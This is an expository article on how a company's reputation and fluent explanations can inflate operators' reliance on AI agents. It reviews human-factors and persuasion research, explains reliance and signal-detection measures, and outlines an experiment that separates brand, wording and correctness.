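# How brand reputation and fluent explanations inflate operator trust in AI agents

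## What operators rely on when they cannot check everything

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a code editor or a web browser, rather than only answering a question. The person who supervises it, the operator, can accept, reject or correct what it does. Human factors research, the study of how people work with machines, examines how operators make that choice. The field developed around autopilots, alarms and process plants, and researchers now apply its vocabulary to AI agents, for example in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*. Unlike an autopilot, an agent usually writes an account of its own work, in good prose and under a company's name. The name and the prose are credibility cues, features that suggest reliability without showing that the output is correct.

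A programmer might have to approve a change that a coding agent has made to an online shop's refund code. The screen shows the name of a well-known product, a clear four-sentence summary (the agent found and corrected a rounding error, and all tests pass), and a thousand lines of altered code. Reading the summary takes less than a minute, but reading the code properly would take the afternoon, and more changes are waiting. The programmer will probably look at some of the code, perhaps the one file that the summary mentions, and then decide. That decision rests partly on the code and partly on the name and the summary, and the programmer may be unable to say how much each mattered.

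### Trust, reliance and scrutiny

In everyday speech, the programmer who approves the change "trusted" the agent, but that word is too broad for research. Trust is an attitude, the operator's expectation that the agent will do the job properly. Reliance is a behaviour, acting on the agent's output or letting its action go ahead. Scrutiny is the checking an operator does before relying on the agent, such as opening the evidence or running a test. Trustworthiness is how well the agent actually does the job.

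The distinction between trust and reliance comes from Lee and See (2004), whose *Trust in Automation* reviews research on trust between people and trust in machines. They define trust as the attitude that someone or something will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person could lose by it. Earlier authors had used the word for an expectation, for a willingness to make oneself vulnerable, and for the resulting behaviour. Lee and See separated these meanings using an older framework from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is the attitude, and factors such as workload, lack of time and operators' confidence in their own skill can also affect the behaviour. The programmer in the example might approve the change despite real misgivings because they have a busy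 afternoon. A count of approvals would then overstate trust, and a questionnaire about trust would fail to predict the approval.

Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. They add two refinements that matter for agents, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. When resolution is poor, a large difference in capability produces only a small difference in trust. Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular function or moment. An agent may be very good at small repairs but poor at restructuring a database, and an operator who has one good overall opinion of it will trust it too much on the second task, even if that opinion is right on average. Calibrated trust therefore has to vary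 with the agent's reliability on the task at hand.

The standard terms for poor use of automation come from Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 review of aviation and other automated work. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which leads to monitoring failures and biased decisions. Disuse is neglect of automation that would have helped, and a common cause is frequent false alarms. Designers often set alarms without considering how rare the dangerous condition is. Abuse is automating a function without regard for what is left to the human, and when designers and managers do this they encourage both misuse and disuse. Lee and See give examples of misuse and disuse. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let it drift off course for 24 hours after the automated navigation system malfunctioned, while some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit.

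For a single output, overreliance means accepting wrong work, underreliance means rejecting correct work, and appropriate reliance means accepting correct work or rejecting wrong work. By these definitions, a programmer who approves code without reading it has relied appropriately if the code happens to be correct, which is one reason to measure scrutiny separately.

### Complacency and automation bias

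The literature usually distinguishes two forms of misuse. Complacency is insufficient monitoring and checking of an automated process. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a system's advice instead of thoroughly examining all the available information. An operator who follows wrong advice makes a commission error. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) found that failure to check the advice explains only some of these errors.

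In their first experiment, Manzey and colleagues put 56 engineering students in charge of a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When a fault occurred, most of the participants received a diagnosis from an automated aid, which they could verify by clicking open the relevant readings, usually two to four. The aid was correct throughout three blocks of work, then named the wrong fault at the end. Eighteen participants followed it. Seven of them had skipped some of the necessary readings, but the other 11 had opened them all, and the readings contradicted the aid. Participants who caught the error slowed down over the contradictory readings, whereas these 11 spent as long on each reading as they did when nothing was wrong. The researchers call this "looking-but-not-seeing".

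In a second experiment, with 88 students, the simulation stopped as soon as a participant had decided whether to accept the aid's false diagnosis, and the participant then had to report what the readings had been. Eleven participants had followed the aid, six of them after incomplete checks. Of the five who had checked everything, four could not correctly report what they had looked at. Three of those four remembered a normal nitrogen flow, which would have fitted the diagnosis, but the flow had been much lower. Only one participant knew that the evidence contradicted the aid and followed it anyway, without a clear reason.

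The numbers are small, and recall measures attention only indirectly, since a person might read a figure correctly and then misremember it to suit the decision. Still, the recall data agree with the timing data from the first experiment. Together they make it hard to treat an opened file as proof of scrutiny, so a log showing that the programmer opened the refund code before approving is weak evidence that the programmer took it in.

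The second experiment also illustrates why trust and scrutiny need to be measured separately. In one group, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. The group's trust ratings dropped sharply, then rose slowly as the aid went on to perform well, but its checking did not fall correspondingly. Over the session, these participants opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, against 92.0% in a comparable group without the early failure. Someone who measured only trust would have expected the two groups to converge.

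The aid in these experiments had no famous maker and produced no persuasive explanations, so automation bias can occur without either. The experiments don't show whether a well-known name or a good explanation makes the bias worse, but the psychology of persuasion and judgment offers ideas for answering that question.

### Source credibility

In the classic experiment on reputation, *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (1951), Hovland and Weiss gave Yale students identical articles attributed to different sources. The four topics included whether an atomic-powered submarine was feasible and whether antihistamines should stay on sale without a prescription. Each topic had one article for and one against, and either could be attributed to a trusted or a distrusted source. For the submarine articles, the sources were the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom about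 94% of the students rated trustworthy, and the Soviet newspaper Pravda, which about 1% rated trustworthy. The students gave their opinions five days before reading, directly afterwards and again four weeks later. Hovland and Weiss presented the first questionnaire as a general opinion survey so that the students would not connect it with the articles.

Sixty-one students attended all three sessions, which gave 244 readings to analyse. Immediately after reading, opinion had moved towards the article in a net 23.0% of cases under a trusted name and 6.6% under a distrusted one (cases that moved towards the article minus cases that moved away). Yet the students had learned the facts about equally well, answering 84.0% and 81.5% of quiz questions correctly. Four weeks later the difference in opinion had disappeared. Agreement with the trusted sources had fallen and agreement with the distrusted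 ones had risen, apparently because readers still remembered the content but no longer connected it with the source. An operator who has to approve a change on the spot must decide before the source's influence has had time to fade.

The result has limits that affect how well it applies to AI agents. It varied by topic, with a difference of 36 points on submarines, while on the future of movie theatres the distrusted columnist did slightly better than the trusted magazine. The experiment had no neutral source, so it is unclear whether a good reputation increases belief or a bad one reduces it, though Hovland and Weiss leaned towards the second explanation. Most importantly, the articles took sides on open controversies, so moving towards Oppenheimer's position was not in itself a mistake, and an experiment of this kind measures persuasion rather than overreliance.

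In the 1980s psychologists developed general theories that could explain such findings. Richard Petty and John Cacioppo distinguished a central route to persuasion, in which people weigh the arguments, from a peripheral route, in which they rely on simple cues such as who is speaking. Shelly Chaiken drew a similar line between systematic and heuristic processing, where a heuristic is a rule of thumb like "experts are usually right". In both theories, people weigh arguments when they have the motivation and ability to do so, and rely on cues when they lack either. The programmer with a thousand lines to read and a busy afternoon has limited ability to weigh arguments, however conscientious. Both theories therefore predict that reputation should matter most where checking is hardest. *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors* (Spain and Bliss, 2009) reports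 a target detection experiment that fits this prediction, in which an "expert" label raised compliance only when the images were hard to read.

The two routes can overlap, though. Hovland and Weiss also asked whether the facts in each article justified its conclusion. Among readers who already agreed with the article, 71.7% said yes when it carried a trusted name and 51.2% when it carried a distrusted one, though the facts and conclusion were the same. A name may lead people to skip weighing the arguments, or it may bias how they weigh them. More time to read would help an operator with the first problem but might do little for the second.

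Similarly, Lee and See write that people judge a machine not only by reasoning from experience but also by the category it seems to belong to and by what others say about it. In one experiment they cite, false alarms had made people slower to respond to warnings, but gossip that understated how often false alarms occurred counteracted the delay. They note that trust based on a category can be fragile, and that it can mislead when people put a system in the wrong category, as might happen with courteous software.

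### Processing fluency

Fluency is how easily a person reads and understands a text, whether or not it is accurate. It can come from clear type, simple wording, rhyme, a coherent order, or having seen the same statement before. People seem poor at telling these sources apart, so they can mistake ease for a sign of truth.

Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, tested whether people are more likely to believe statements that are easier to read. They showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements of the form "City A is in Country B" on a white screen. Some appeared in red or blue, which stood out well, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which were somewhat harder to read. The students judged the statements true slightly more often when the colour was easy to see, even though colour carries no information about geography.

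This finding has not held up well. Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, varied colour contrast in two online studies and found no effect on judged truth, even though participants read the high-contrast statements faster. Combining their data with published studies, they conclude that the contrast effect may be less robust than psychologists had thought. The evidence for repetition is stronger. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants and found that people rate repeated statements as truer by about 0.37 standard deviations, after correcting for the tendency of small studies to report large effects. Fluency is the leading explanation, but another possibility is that repetition strengthens the links between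 related ideas in memory.

These findings have to be applied to agents cautiously. Participants mostly judged single trivia statements they could not check. A summary of a code change is longer, and the operator usually knows something about the subject and can inspect the code. Fluency research therefore offers a plausible mechanism but no estimate of how large the effect is in this setting. A strong source cue may also override the effect of fluency. In the first experiment of *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings*, participants based their judgments entirely on whether a statement came from an expert, a layperson or an unknown source, and decorative pictures meant to ease processing made no difference. Earlier work that used repetition instead of pictures had found that people add the two kinds of cue together.

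### When a cue is a fair guide

Operators who cannot check everything can reasonably treat a company's reputation and clear writing as evidence about whether to trust an agent. A company that has shipped dependable tools for years has given people a reason to expect another one, and a programmer who understands a problem can usually explain the solution better than one who does not.

In *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Unkelbach (2010) use Bayes' theorem to argue that ease of processing is a reliable cue to truth as long as most of the statements a person has met are true. They also cite evidence that people learn this connection and can unlearn it. In one experiment, participants judged hard-to-read statements truer after a training phase in which all the easily read statements were false.

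The same theorem shows how a cue that served well with human colleagues could lose its value with an agent. For a clear explanation it says:

odds that the work is right, given a clear explanation = odds beforehand × (share of right work with a clear explanation ÷ share of wrong work with a clear explanation)

Suppose, with invented figures, that 80% of changes are right, and that human programmers clearly explain 60% of their right changes but only 20% of their wrong ones. A clear explanation then raises the chance that a change is right from 80% to about 92%. Now suppose an agent is also right 80% of the time, but clearly explains 95% of its right changes and 90% of its wrong ones. A clear explanation from the agent raises the chance only to about 81%. An operator who still adds 12 points for clarity is applying to the agent a habit that was sound with human programmers.

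A cue inflates trust only when it raises reliance by more than the agent's accuracy warrants. If operators approve 70 of 100 changes from an unknown agent and 85 of 100 from a famous one, the difference alone doesn't show whether the agent's fame inflated their trust. If 90 of the famous agent's 100 changes are right, all 85 approvals could be correct, but if only 70 are right, at least 15 of the approved changes are wrong.

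## Measuring whether trust is too high

Suppose an agent makes 100 changes, 70 of them correct, and operators approve 85. They may have approved all 70 correct changes and 15 of the 30 wrong ones, catching half the errors. Or they may have approved all 30 wrong changes and rejected 15 correct ones, catching no errors. The approval count is the same in both cases, so to tell them apart, a researcher has to compare the operators' decision on each change with whether that change was correct.

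### Four outcomes

An output is right or wrong, and the operator accepts or rejects it.

| | Operator accepts | Operator rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Output is right | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| Output is wrong | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance, and error recovery if the operator then puts the work right |

Three rates follow from these outcomes:

- overreliance rate = wrong outputs accepted ÷ all wrong outputs
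- underreliance rate = right outputs rejected ÷ all right outputs
- error recovery rate = wrong outputs rejected and put right ÷ all wrong outputs

In the example, the operators who caught half the errors have an overreliance rate of 50% and an underreliance rate of zero. Those who caught none have rates of 100% and about 21%. The denominators matter because an operator who accepts two wrong changes in a hundred can seem careful even if those were the only wrong ones, which makes the overreliance rate 100%.

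Recovering from an agent's error takes more than rejecting its output. On a yes-or-no question, rejecting the wrong answer leaves only the right one, but a programmer who rejects an agent's faulty change to the refund code may then write another faulty change. A measure that records only whether the programmer rejected the agent's change would count this as a success.

Many studies report accuracy, the share of final decisions that are right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on reliance, of which 16 reported accuracy, 13 overreliance and only 8 underreliance. A drop in overreliance alone doesn't show whether people have become better at judging the AI's advice or now just reject more of it. Accuracy can also mislead, because if the AI is usually right, anything that makes people accept more of its advice will raise accuracy.

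An experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) illustrates the problem with accuracy. Adding explanations to AI advice raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the explanations had a similar effect on how often people followed right and wrong advice. People corrected wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference easily explained by chance. The gain therefore doesn't show that explanations helped people recognise errors.

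### The operator's own first answer

A person who accepts right advice may simply have reached the same answer alone. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore ask people to answer first, then show them the AI's advice and let them answer again. They count only the cases in which the first answer and the advice differ and one of them is right. This gives two measures:

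- relative AI reliance = switches to right advice ÷ all cases where the person was wrong and the AI right
- relative self-reliance = own right answers kept ÷ all cases where the person was right and the AI wrong

Both measures run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. Low relative self-reliance means that people often abandon right answers when the AI advises otherwise, which is the clearest sign of overreliance in either measure.

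Too little trust can be a larger problem than too much. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, analysed ten datasets on tasks ranging from skin cancer diagnosis to spotting fake hotel reviews. When the AI disagreed with people and was right, they adopted its answer only 34% of the time. When it disagreed and was wrong, they kept their own answer 80% of the time. Since the AI was right in 77% of all cases, these people lost more by ignoring good advice than by following bad advice.

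Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, used the same pair of measures with 400 people and a language model. On logic questions from the American law school admission test, people who saw ordinary advice scored 0.66 for AI reliance and 0.44 for self-reliance. For another group, the researchers highlighted the words the model had been unsure of. That group scored higher on self-reliance, at 0.62, but lower on AI reliance, at 0.52, though the difference in AI reliance could be chance. The overall pattern looks more like general caution than better judgement, although the self-reliance scores alone would make the highlighting look like a success.

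Bo and colleagues also divide the rate of following right advice by the rate of following wrong advice. A ratio of 1 means that people follow both equally often. The ratio doesn't show how much people rely on the AI, though. It is 2 for people who follow 90% of right advice and 45% of wrong advice, and also for people who have nearly stopped using the AI and follow only 10% and 5%.

Measures that start from a person's first answer have two drawbacks for work with agents. First, they leave out every case in which the person and the AI agree, including those where both are wrong. In Berger and colleagues' data, people and AI agreed about two thirds of the time, and they seem to have shared many errors. When the AI wrongly disagreed with one person, a second person who had not seen its answer gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time. An operator who shares an agent's misconception will approve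 its faulty work, and these measures will not count that approval.

Asking for a first answer is also impractical for large tasks, since a programmer can't write a thousand lines of code just to have something to compare with the agent's version. Where a first answer is feasible, asking for it changes the behaviour under study, because it makes people think before they see the advice. Bo and colleagues acknowledge this and note that many users will skip that step in ordinary use.

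For numerical answers, researchers often use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

*Decline, Adopt, or Compromise* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2022) gives an example in which a person first estimates 150, receives the advice 163 and settles on 155. The weight on the advice is the change in the person's estimate divided by the gap between the first estimate and the advice, which here is 5 ÷ 13, or 0.38. A weight of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and 1 means that they adopted it fully. An average of 0.5 can come from a group in which everyone goes halfway, or from one in which half adopt the advice and half ignore it.

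When people estimated the number of beans in a jar, Bo and colleagues found that 79.7% of trials counted as reliance if any move towards the advice was enough, but 32.7% did if the move had to be almost complete. The formula also becomes unreliable when the advice is close to the first estimate. One participant who started at 600, received the advice 544 and ended at 4,480 had a weight of −69.3.

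The weight of advice doesn't depend on whether the advice was right, so a high value can't by itself show overreliance. A low value can also understate the influence of the advice. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* raises the possibility that people make some use of advice even when its weight is zero. They might keep their original estimate but become more confident in it.

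### Why a trust questionnaire is not enough

Asking operators how much they trust the agent would take much less work, and 20 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review collected ratings of some kind. But a rating alone doesn't show whether trust is too high or too low, because that depends on how often the agent is right. Six out of seven might be reasonable for an agent that is right 95% of the time but far too high for one that is right 60% of the time. Two operators can also give the same rating but approve completely different changes.

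People's trust in an adviser may not match how much they rely on it. A busy programmer may approve a change despite misgivings, and, as Schemmer and colleagues point out, people who trust an adviser in general can still decide that a particular piece of advice is wrong. Once other measures have shown that operators accept wrong work, a questionnaire can help explain why.

### Discrimination and leniency

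An operator may accept wrong work because they can't tell it from right work, or because they are willing to accept almost anything. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell signals from noise, separates these two causes. It assumes that each output gives the operator a strong or weak impression of being right. Right outputs give a stronger impression on average, but the two ranges overlap. The operator accepts any output whose impression is stronger than a personal cutoff.

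Let H be the acceptance rate for right output and F the acceptance rate for wrong output, which is the overreliance rate. Then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] ÷ 2

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Discrimination, d′, is the distance, in standard deviations, between the average impressions that right and wrong outputs make. It is zero when the operator accepts both equally often. Leniency, c, is the position of the operator's cutoff for accepting an output. A negative c means that the operator leans towards accepting, and a positive c towards rejecting.

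An operator who accepts 84% of right work and 50% of wrong work has a d′ of about 1 and a c of about −0.5. If a stern warning lowers those rates to 69% and 31%, overreliance falls by 19 points and c rises to zero, but d′ stays at about 1. The operator has become stricter but no better at telling right work from wrong. Berger and colleagues apply the same formulas to AI advice. Overall, their participants followed 34% of right advice and 20% of wrong advice, which gives a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about +0.63, so they were poor at telling right advice from wrong and leaned towards rejecting it.

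The formulas need an adjustment when an operator accepts everything or nothing, because z is infinite at 0% and 100%. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses a common correction, which adds 0.5 to the number of acceptances and 1 to the number of outputs. An operator who accepts four right outputs out of four then has a rate of 4.5 ÷ 5, or 90%. With so few outputs per person, the correction strongly affects the result. Pooling responses across people reduces this effect, but if their cutoffs differ, it usually makes d′ look smaller than it is for the typical person. The model also assumes that impressions of right and wrong work vary equally, which may not be true.

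### A worked example with exam answers

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) studied how explanations affect people who can't check an answer themselves. They recruited high school graduates online and gave each of them eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. A language model, DeepSeek R1, had answered four of the eight correctly and four incorrectly. Participants judged whether each answer was right and earned three dollars plus 25 cents for each correct judgement.

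There were five groups of 25 people. The first saw only the answer. The second also saw the full reasoning trace, the intermediate text that the model produced before answering, and the third saw a summary of the trace. The fourth saw a one-sided explanation by a different model, which was told to explain why the answer was correct. The fifth saw arguments for and against the answer. The values of d′ and c in the table were calculated from the acceptance rates.

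| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c | Accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | −0.18 | 47.3% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 | 43.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | −0.22 | 43.6% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | −0.39 | 41.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 | 40.9% |

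In the study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw a reasoning trace accepted 14.6 points more of the right answers than people who saw only the answer, and practically the same share of the wrong ones. They were more lenient, but they were also better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and did this as well as the group that saw arguments for and against. These results don't support the paper's description of traces as "persuasive but not informative", or its conclusion that only arguments for and against genuinely helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. The description fits one-sided explanations better, since they also increased acceptance of wrong answers, but even they increased acceptance of right answers more.

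Showing people arguments for and against an answer improved discrimination about as much as showing them a trace, but barely changed their leniency (c), so they accepted fewer answers, both wrong and right, than with a trace. The arguments against did not have to identify a real flaw. For an integral that the AI had solved correctly, they listed mistakes someone might make, such as forgetting a factor of one half.

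Participants' ratings may explain why traces carried some information. Participants said 43.5% of the traces did not help them understand how the AI reached its answer. They accepted only 35.6% of the answers that came with those traces, and judged two thirds of them correctly, because most of those answers were wrong. When they found a trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged only 55.8% correctly. Unconvincing traces apparently gave participants a useful warning, though they still accepted many wrong answers when a trace convinced them. The one-sided explanations probably gave fewer such warnings, because the model that wrote them had to defend every answer, right or wrong. Participants rated these explanations helpful 83.0% of the time, more than any other kind, so a team choosing explanations by user ratings would have picked them, even though participants accepted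 the most wrong answers with them.

Accuracy also varied with whether participants said, before each problem, that they could solve it. Among those who said they could not, accuracy was 46.7% with the answer alone, 51.2% with a one-sided explanation, 56.7% with arguments for and against, and 58.9% with a trace. Those who thought they could solve it given more time were most accurate with arguments for and against, at 64.0%. Those who said they knew the answer immediately were most accurate with no explanation, at 80.0%, but there were probably few such responses.

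All these differences are uncertain. Arguments for and against led to significantly higher accuracy than the answer alone, and to significantly fewer acceptances of wrong answers than one-sided explanations. Palod and colleagues found no difference in accuracy between traces and arguments for and against, and their regressions don't compare traces with the answer alone. If we treat every response as independent, each d′ has a standard error of about 0.18. The gap of 0.42 between traces and the answer alone is then about 1.6 times the standard error of the difference, which is too small to rule out chance. The data don't fit the claim that traces merely persuade, but they don't prove that traces help.

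The last column is what Palod and colleagues call false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong. They write that traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased it, yet it was highest with the answer alone. They attribute that figure to participants' limited knowledge of the subject. The rate also depends on how often the AI is wrong:

false trust = (share wrong × F) ÷ (share wrong × F + share right × H)

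When half the answers are wrong, the acceptance rates for traces give a false trust rate of 41.9%. If only one answer in ten were wrong and people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, false trust would be about 7%. A manager can use the rate to see how much approved work is faulty, but not to compare how careful different agents' operators are, unless the agents are equally reliable.

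### When less checking is right

In the same hypothetical case, with one answer in ten wrong, people who saw traces would judge about 72% of the answers correctly, compared with about 66% for people who saw arguments for and against. Someone who accepted every answer unread would be right 90% of the time but would have an overreliance rate of 100%. Whether that is too much trust depends on how serious the consequences of the errors are.

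Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, criticise the usual definition of appropriate reliance on similar grounds. Under that definition, whether people relied appropriately depends on how a case turned out, though they could only know how likely the AI was to be right. The definition also counts all mistakes equally, even those made when the AI and the person were about equally likely to be right.

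Their alternative starts with the payoff of an ideal decision-maker, who always makes the better choice between the AI's answer and the person's own, given the available information. They then calculate the highest possible payoff for someone who, when the two answers differ, follows the AI as often as the participants did. Suppose the ideal payoff is $90, the highest at the participants' rate is $86, and the participants earned $74. Following the AI too often or too rarely cost them $4, and following it in the wrong cases cost them $12. A warning to trust the AI less, or more, could recover at most the $4.

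In signal detection terms, the best cutoff depends on how common errors are and on the payoffs of the four outcomes, as *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) sets out. For an operator deciding whether to accept:

best c = ln[(share wrong ÷ share right) × (loss from accepting wrong work ÷ loss from rejecting right work)] ÷ d′

In the exam experiment, half the answers were wrong, and accepting a wrong answer cost 25 cents, the same as rejecting a right one, so the best c was zero. All five groups were more lenient than that, which is evidence of too much trust. If only one answer in ten were wrong and d′ were 0.57, the best c would be about −3.8, or accepting almost every answer. At that error rate, the best c would return to zero if accepting a wrong answer cost nine times as much as rejecting a right one.

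People tend to adjust too little to such changes. *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (2020) describes studies, on tasks from quality inspection to military target detection, in which people moved their cutoff less than changes in error rates and payoffs required. Operators may therefore stay too strict when an agent improves, and too lenient when they move it to work where errors do more harm.

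Operators also have to decide whether to check at all. Checking pays when

error rate × loss from an error × chance that checking catches it > cost of checking

Suppose 4% of an agent's changes are wrong, an undetected error costs $500 on average, and a review catches 60% of errors. A review is worth 4% × $500 × 60% = $12, so one that costs $6 is worthwhile. At an error rate of 2% the same review would only break even, and below that an operator could sensibly approve changes without reading them. A complete calculation would also subtract the cost of false alarms. If reviewers wrongly send back 5% of the correct changes, at $50 each, the value of a review falls from $12 to $9.60.

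Credibility cues can change this calculation even when the agent's work stays the same. If a confident summary lowers the chance that a reviewer notices an error from 60% to 30%, the $12 review is worth only $6. The team could drop the review to save money, or change how it presents the work so that reviewers catch more errors.

The figures must also be specific to each type of work. An average error rate of 4% might combine 1% on small repairs with 15% on database changes, and only the database changes would justify a $6 review. Error rates can also change. A team that stops reviewing small repairs because few are wrong won't notice if the next version of the agent makes more mistakes, so the team has to keep checking a random sample of them, even though most of those checks will cost more than they save.

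## Designing a test that separates name, wording and correctness

In ordinary work, an agent's name, its wording and the correctness of its output tend to vary together. A well-known company may also have the better agent, and a model that explains clearly may also program well. Operators who approve more of an agent's work could be responding to any of the three, and records of real work aren't enough to determine which. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) compares how people on GitHub, a code-hosting site, review changes by agents and by human programmers, but it doesn't control for the size or complexity of the changes, either of which could explain a difference. An experiment can separate the three because the researcher decides which name and wording go with each output.

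### A model from financial advice

*Trustworthy FinAInce* (Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha, 2026) reports an experiment that varied the writing style and source label of financial advice separately. The researchers wrote eight scenarios, on topics such as credit card debt and travel insurance, and had ChatGPT answer each one. They checked the answers, then rewrote each by hand in two styles, that of a certified financial planner and that of an online community, keeping the facts, figures and recommendation the same. Each of 285 American adults rated four pieces of advice, giving 1,140 ratings. Of these participants, 100 saw labels that matched the style, 92 saw no labels, and 93 saw wrong labels, such as an AI label on advice written in the planner's style.

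Because some of the advice carried the wrong label, the effect of the planner's prose could be separated from the effect of the planner's label. The planner's style raised people's stated willingness to follow the advice by about 0.17 standard deviations over the AI style, and the expert label raised it by about 0.21 standard deviations over no label. Kapadia and colleagues found no sign that the effect of style depended on the label, and they describe the two effects as largely additive.

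That finding comes from an exploratory analysis and is weaker than it sounds. The expert label had a barely statistically significant effect on willingness to follow the advice, and no statistically significant effect on trust. The study could easily have missed a modest interaction between style and label, because detecting one takes far more people than detecting either effect alone.

The design also needs changes before it can test operators' trust in agents. The labels named an AI, an expert and an online community, not companies. Participants said whether they would feel comfortable following the advice, but never had to act on it. Kapadia and colleagues had checked every recommendation, so participants had no bad advice to accept and the study could not measure overreliance.

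### Collecting outputs and errors

The researcher should start with real agent outputs whose correctness can be established. For code, the researcher could run an agent on tasks that come with hidden tests. The agent's natural mistakes are realistic, but the researcher knows only about those the tests reveal. The researcher can also seed errors by placing known mistakes among the outputs. These are certain to be wrong, but may not look like mistakes an agent would make. In the refund example, the researcher could restore the old rounding rule in one of the two places that use it and leave the summary unchanged. Seeded errors are more realistic when they copy the kinds of mistakes the agent has actually made.

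People outside the study should then try to find each error in the time operators will have. If hardly anyone can, the test can't reliably show whether a name or a good summary makes operators miss errors they would otherwise catch. Guo and colleagues found a related flaw when they reanalysed an earlier experiment on AI advice. The AI consistently outperformed the people, so the design was poorly suited to showing whether the two could do better together.

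The share of wrong outputs in the test is a compromise between realism and length. If the agent is wrong 5% of the time, an operator has to review 100 outputs to see five errors. At 25%, 20 outputs are enough, but operators who see errors that often will probably become stricter than they are at work. The comparison between names may still hold, but the share of errors that operators accept in the test is then a poor guide to the share they accept in practice.

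Accuracy and the difficulty of the errors have to be the same under every name and wording. The simplest way to ensure this is rotation, in which each output appears under every name and wording, each time to different people. *Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026) also rotated correctness, pairing news articles with reader comments so that every article appeared with a sound comment for some participants and a fallacious one for others. Order matters too, since an early error can affect how people judge later outputs. *Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2025), an experiment on AI-assisted diagnosis of imaginary creatures, made the first six AI recommendations correct for everyone.

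### Swapping the name

Real company names carry the reputations that a manager choosing between two products cares about, but the researcher can't control what those reputations contain. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) reports that 54% of people who had heard of ChatGPT but never used it ranked it among their three most trusted platforms, and 60% did so for Gemini. Other participants will have used these products for years. A test with real names therefore mixes the effects of fame and experience, and its result may no longer hold if a scandal changes the company's reputation. The researcher also has to attribute faulty work to a company that didn't produce it.

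An invented name avoids these problems, but it has no reputation until the researcher supplies one, perhaps in a sentence about the maker's customers and years in business. The test then measures the effect of that sentence. *The Popular Get More Popular* (2026), an audit of brand bias in AI search engines, put both real and invented brands on otherwise fixed web pages. Its design allowed for the possibility that a model might treat a real brand on an invented product as odd. A programmer who knows that a company makes no coding agent might also find the pairing odd.

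The test also needs a condition with no name, the baseline that Hovland and Weiss lacked. But people who see no label still guess who made the work. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025), an experiment on policy messages, 39% of those who saw no label thought a person had written the message and 31% thought an AI had. Researchers should therefore ask all participants at the end who they think made the work. They can also check whether the text itself reveals who made it, as the brand audit did by removing all names from a page and asking models to identify the brand.

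### What happens when only the label changes

Several experiments have swapped human and AI labels on identical text, with results that seem to conflict. Gallegos and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans a message supporting a policy. They told some that it came from an expert AI model, others that it came from a human policy expert, and the rest nothing about its source. The messages moved support by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. The effect was 1.04 points smaller with the AI label than with the human label, a difference well within chance, although about nine in ten participants believed the label they saw.

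In *Label Effects*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 40 people each read 12 answers containing health information. Participants trusted the answers slightly more under a human label (3.80 out of 5 on average) than under an AI label (3.67). Eye tracking showed that they looked more at the text under the AI label and more at the label when it was human.

The largest effect appeared in the study by Nahar and colleagues, where 505 people each judged the logic of 32 comments. Sound comments received similar ratings under every label. Fallacious comments averaged 3.35 out of 5 when participants thought a person had written them, against 2.53 under an AI label and 2.40 with no label. People who saw "human" or "human with AI assistance" also finished about three minutes sooner. The human label seems to have lowered scrutiny, rather than the AI label raising it, since fallacies received similarly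 low ratings with an AI label and with no label.

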